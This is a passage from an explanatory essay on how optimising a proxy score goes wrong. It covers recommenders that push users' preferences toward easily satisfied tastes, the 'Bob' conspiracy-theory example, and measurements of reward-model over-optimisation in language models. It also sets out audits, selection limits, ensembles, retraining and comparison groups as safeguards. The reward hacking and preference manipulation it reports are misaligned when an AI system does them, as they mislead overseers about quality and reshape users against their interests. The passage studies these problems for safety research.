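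The model assumes that users know how good an item is for them before they consume it. This limits how much producers can rely on tricks, because they have to offset them with quality. A lecturer who invents quotations faces no such limit if students can't tell that they're invented, so the model probably understates the problem for considered judgments.

### Systems that change the judge

A recommender can also raise its score by changing what people like. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) points out that some preferences are easier to satisfy than others, perhaps because more content exists for them or they lead to more clicks. A system that maximises engagement over a long period therefore has an incentive to move users towards those preferences. In the paper's simulation, such a recommender drove users'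 tastes to a single point. A recommender that considered only the next click did the same to a lesser degree.

The simulated users followed a model of preference change from earlier research, so the result shows that the incentive can exist, but not how strongly it affects people on real platforms. Carroll and colleagues say that nobody had yet measured how much harmful influence occurs in practice.

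In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask which preferences a system should satisfy when it can change them. Their example is Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would come to want them if the system showed them to him. He rates the first exposure at −100 and each later one at +100. If the system adds up his ratings as he gives them, the total is positive from the third exposure and reaches 800 after ten, so the system scores well by turning him into a conspiracy theorist.

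Using Bob's initial preferences for every rating solves the problem in this case. But if he had started as a conspiracy theorist, the system would keep showing him conspiracy theories under the same rule, which might prevent him from changing his mind. The researchers compared eight ways of deciding which preferences count. Each either permitted undesirable influence or was so cautious that the system could do nothing in many situations.

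Some changes are welcome, since people often have to try something before they know whether they like it. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) argues that what people learn about their own preferences depends on how their experiences vary. If every history lecture a student sees has a charismatic speaker, she can't tell whether she likes history or charisma. More varied lectures would let her find out, but a feed that keeps showing her the same combination could leave her mistaken indefinitely.

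### Measurements on language models

In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured how far a language model could optimise a preference model's score before the results got worse. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they replaced the human judge with a preference model with six billion parameters, which they called the "gold" model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller preference models, with between three million and three billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised for a small model's score and measured how the gold score changed.

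They optimised either with reinforcement learning or with *best-of-n* sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the system keeps the one with the highest score, as the lecture site does when it picks the best of 1,000. *KL divergence* measures the strength of the optimisation by how far the distribution of final answers has moved from the original model's. For best-of-n it is about log n − 1, or 5.9 for n = 1,000.

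The gold score first rose and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gains in gold score followed

d(α − βd) for best-of-n and d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β depend on the preference model. Under the first formula, the gain is greatest at d = α/2β and disappears at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Preference models that were larger or had more training data held up better. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, they were hardly better than chance.

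Independent normal errors can't explain the fall, because they only make the gold score rise more slowly. Gao and colleagues mostly blame answers unlike those in the training data. For example, longer answers may be better within the usual range, so a preference model learns to reward length, and optimisation then produces answers far longer than anyone wants. Kwa and colleagues found that scores from two openly available preference models looked light-tailed, so they suspect that the error depends on value. But light-tailed scores don't prove that the errors are light-tailed, and the search covered only a tiny part of the possible answers.

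Later research found the same pattern in methods that train a language model on comparisons without a separate preference model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's verdicts as the gold standard and found that the reinforcement-learning formula fitted the results well. Correcting for length changed the tradeoff but didn't prevent the decline, and may have made it worse. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that over-optimisation is consistent across training methods and model sizes.

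Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, made the newest measurements of how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. They trained preference models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons from a gold model with 70 billion parameters. For each preference model, they found the value of n, up to 8,192, that gave the highest gold score. This peak rose roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. The formula explained 99% of the variation for their smallest preference model, though one based on log M did almost as well.

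They also derived a theoretical limit for values that are normally distributed with a standard deviation of σ. If K is the permitted KL divergence and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given question, the gain is at most

σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Under this formula, the benefit of additional data diminishes quickly. If p is one half, increasing the number of comparisons from 1,000 to a million raises the part of the limit that depends on data by only about 41%. The formula also suggests that the amount of optimisation, K, should grow with log(pM), so a team using best-of-n should increase n roughly in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons it has. Selecting less than this wastes data, while selecting more risks over-optimising.

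All these measurements use a language model as the judge, so they miss any difference between the judge's labels and what people would conclude after careful thought. Gao and colleagues name this as their main limitation. In experiments by Wen and colleagues, wrong answers became more convincing to human evaluators, which shows that this difference can matter.

### Checking what the system selects

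The most direct safeguard is to collect slow labels on the items the system chose. Suppose historians check the featured lecture on each of 50 days. If their verdicts contain few slips, they would give the average value of such lectures with a standard error of about 0.10. That average would be about 2.3, give or take 0.2, compared with the 4.58 expected from the scores. Fifty checks would also detect a gap of only 0.3 about four times out of five. At $100 per check, they would cost $5,000.

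Checking 50 random lectures from the catalogue would not reveal the gap, because the overrated lectures would balance the underrated ones and the average error would be close to zero. If the site had checked only a random sample, it would have concluded that its score was unbiased and missed the bias in the lectures on the home page.

Historians can also improve the choice itself by checking the ten highest-scoring lectures each day and featuring the best of them. The featured lecture then has an expected value of about 3.0, compared with 2.29 for the highest-scoring lecture and 3.24 for the best in the catalogue, so ten checks recover about three quarters of what the site was losing. This is practical for a home page, but not for a video feed that makes millions of choices an hour.

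Audits of selected items expose heavy-tailed errors quickly, because the items turn out to be ordinary. They also expose producers' tricks if historians can recognise the tricks and producers can't predict which lectures will be checked. Omitted features are harder to detect. A historian who checks lectures one at a time may approve all 50 without noticing that they are all about the same war. Diversity is a property of the whole selection, so someone also has to judge the feed as a student sees it.

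A random audit sample is still needed to find excellent lectures with low scores, which an audit of the winners never includes, and to show whether the catalogue as a whole is changing. If average quality falls by half a point in the year after a new ranking is introduced, lecturers may be responding to the ranking, and the site should look for the cause.

### Limiting selection and combining predictors

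If the people running a site don't know how its prediction errors are distributed, they can limit how strongly they select. Picking at random from the top 5% of 1,000 lectures, instead of taking the highest-scoring one, lowers the expected value by about 0.8 if the errors are normally distributed, but raises it by about 0.8 if they have the heavy tails in the earlier example. This is a reasonable precaution until an audit shows which case applies.

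The type of limit matters. Random choice from the top 5% never makes any lecture more than 20 times as likely to be featured as it would be under random choice from all lectures. A limit on KL divergence restricts only an average. Kwa and colleagues prove that if scores are heavy-tailed, a language model can reach an arbitrarily high expected score with almost no KL divergence, by very occasionally producing an answer with an extremely high score. In the reinforcement-learning experiments of Gao and colleagues, a penalty on KL divergence had the same effect on the gold score as stopping the training early.

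Limits help with omitted features for the same reason. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, the feed was best partway through optimisation, but the score kept rising after that, so the designers would need slow labels to know when to stop. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if a system could leave the omitted features unchanged, every gain in a suitable score would be a real gain. They acknowledge, however, that it is difficult to protect a large number of unlisted features.

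Limits also give producers less reason to keep adding tricks once their lectures are safely in the top 5%, though producers still have a reason to use tricks to get there.

Another approach is to average several predictors. If the site had four scores like the original one, with independent errors, the best of 1,000 by their average would have an expected value of 2.90 instead of 2.29. But predictors trained on the same data make many of the same mistakes. If all four share half of their error variance, the expected value is 2.54, and even an unlimited number of such predictors would give only 2.65. Aouad and colleagues cite several studies in which groups of preference models reduced over-optimisation. The title of one, by Eisenstein and colleagues, says that such groups "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

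Averaging predictions doesn't correct for a feature that all the predictors omit, and it makes the score harder for producers to game only if a trick that inflates one prediction doesn't inflate the others.

Disagreement between predictors is also a useful sign that the system should abstain and ask a person, as is a score higher than any in the labelled sample. The typical winner, at 4.58, would exceed every score in that sample, which is one reason to send the top few lectures to historians. Abstention fails when all the predictors are confidently wrong about a lecture that looks ordinary, and it gives producers an incentive to make their tricks look ordinary.

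### Retraining

A site's natural response to producers who game its model is to retrain it regularly on new slow labels, because these cover content that uses the producers' latest tricks. Producers will then look for other tricks, so how well retraining works depends on whether the site can collect labels faster than producers can adapt.

Gao and colleagues used their formula for reinforcement learning to estimate the benefit of retraining the preference model. If a developer covers the same total distance d in k rounds, with a new preference model for each, the final gold score rises by βd log k. Each doubling of the number of rounds therefore adds the same amount. Retraining doesn't change the α term, which includes the loss from ordinary random error. This calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, which the researchers didn't test.

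Retraining can make the predictor account for omitted features if the slow labels cover them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a designer who can score only a few features at a time can still keep improving the outcome by repeatedly switching to the ones that currently matter most. In the feed example, she would switch from revenue to diversity once diversity became scarce. This works only if she updates the score before the system has moved too far and the system doesn't waste resources or prevent her from intervening.

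But if the system has changed the people who supply the labels, retraining makes matters worse. A model retrained on Bob's latest ratings will learn that he loves conspiracy theories. Training only on his old ratings would avoid this, but it would ignore anything he had since learned for good reasons.

### What audits can't catch

An audit compares a score with slow labels, so it can't detect a mistake that both contain. Suppose a fifth of the variation in historians' verdicts comes from their trust in an unreliable archive, and the rest reflects what they would conclude if they knew about its faults. An audit of the featured lectures would still give an average of 2.29, but about 0.46 of that would come from trust in the archive. More checks by the same historians would make that average more precise without removing the error. The site would need evidence that doesn't depend on the archive,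 such as a verdict from a historian who works from other sources, or a later discovery that settles the question.

Changes in the judge are hard to detect because they make the results look better. If students judge the featured lectures and the site has gradually shaped their tastes, each year's audit will show higher approval. Historians who don't use the site can still check its facts, but they can't say what the students would have wanted without it.

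A comparison group can reveal whether a recommender has changed its users. The 2022 paper by Carroll and colleagues suggests estimating how users' preferences would develop under random recommendations, then flagging recommenders that cause preferences to develop very differently. In their simulation, a recommender trained with a penalty for causing such differences avoided the manipulative behaviour and still produced engagement. A lecture site could keep a small group of students on random recommendations for a year, then ask both groups to judge the same lectures. If the groups disagree, the site has probably changed what its users value or what they know.

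The comparison can't show whether that change was good for them. One student may have developed an interest in medieval history, and another a taste for hostile arguments between historians. Both would differ from the comparison group, and a penalty based only on the size of the difference would treat them alike.
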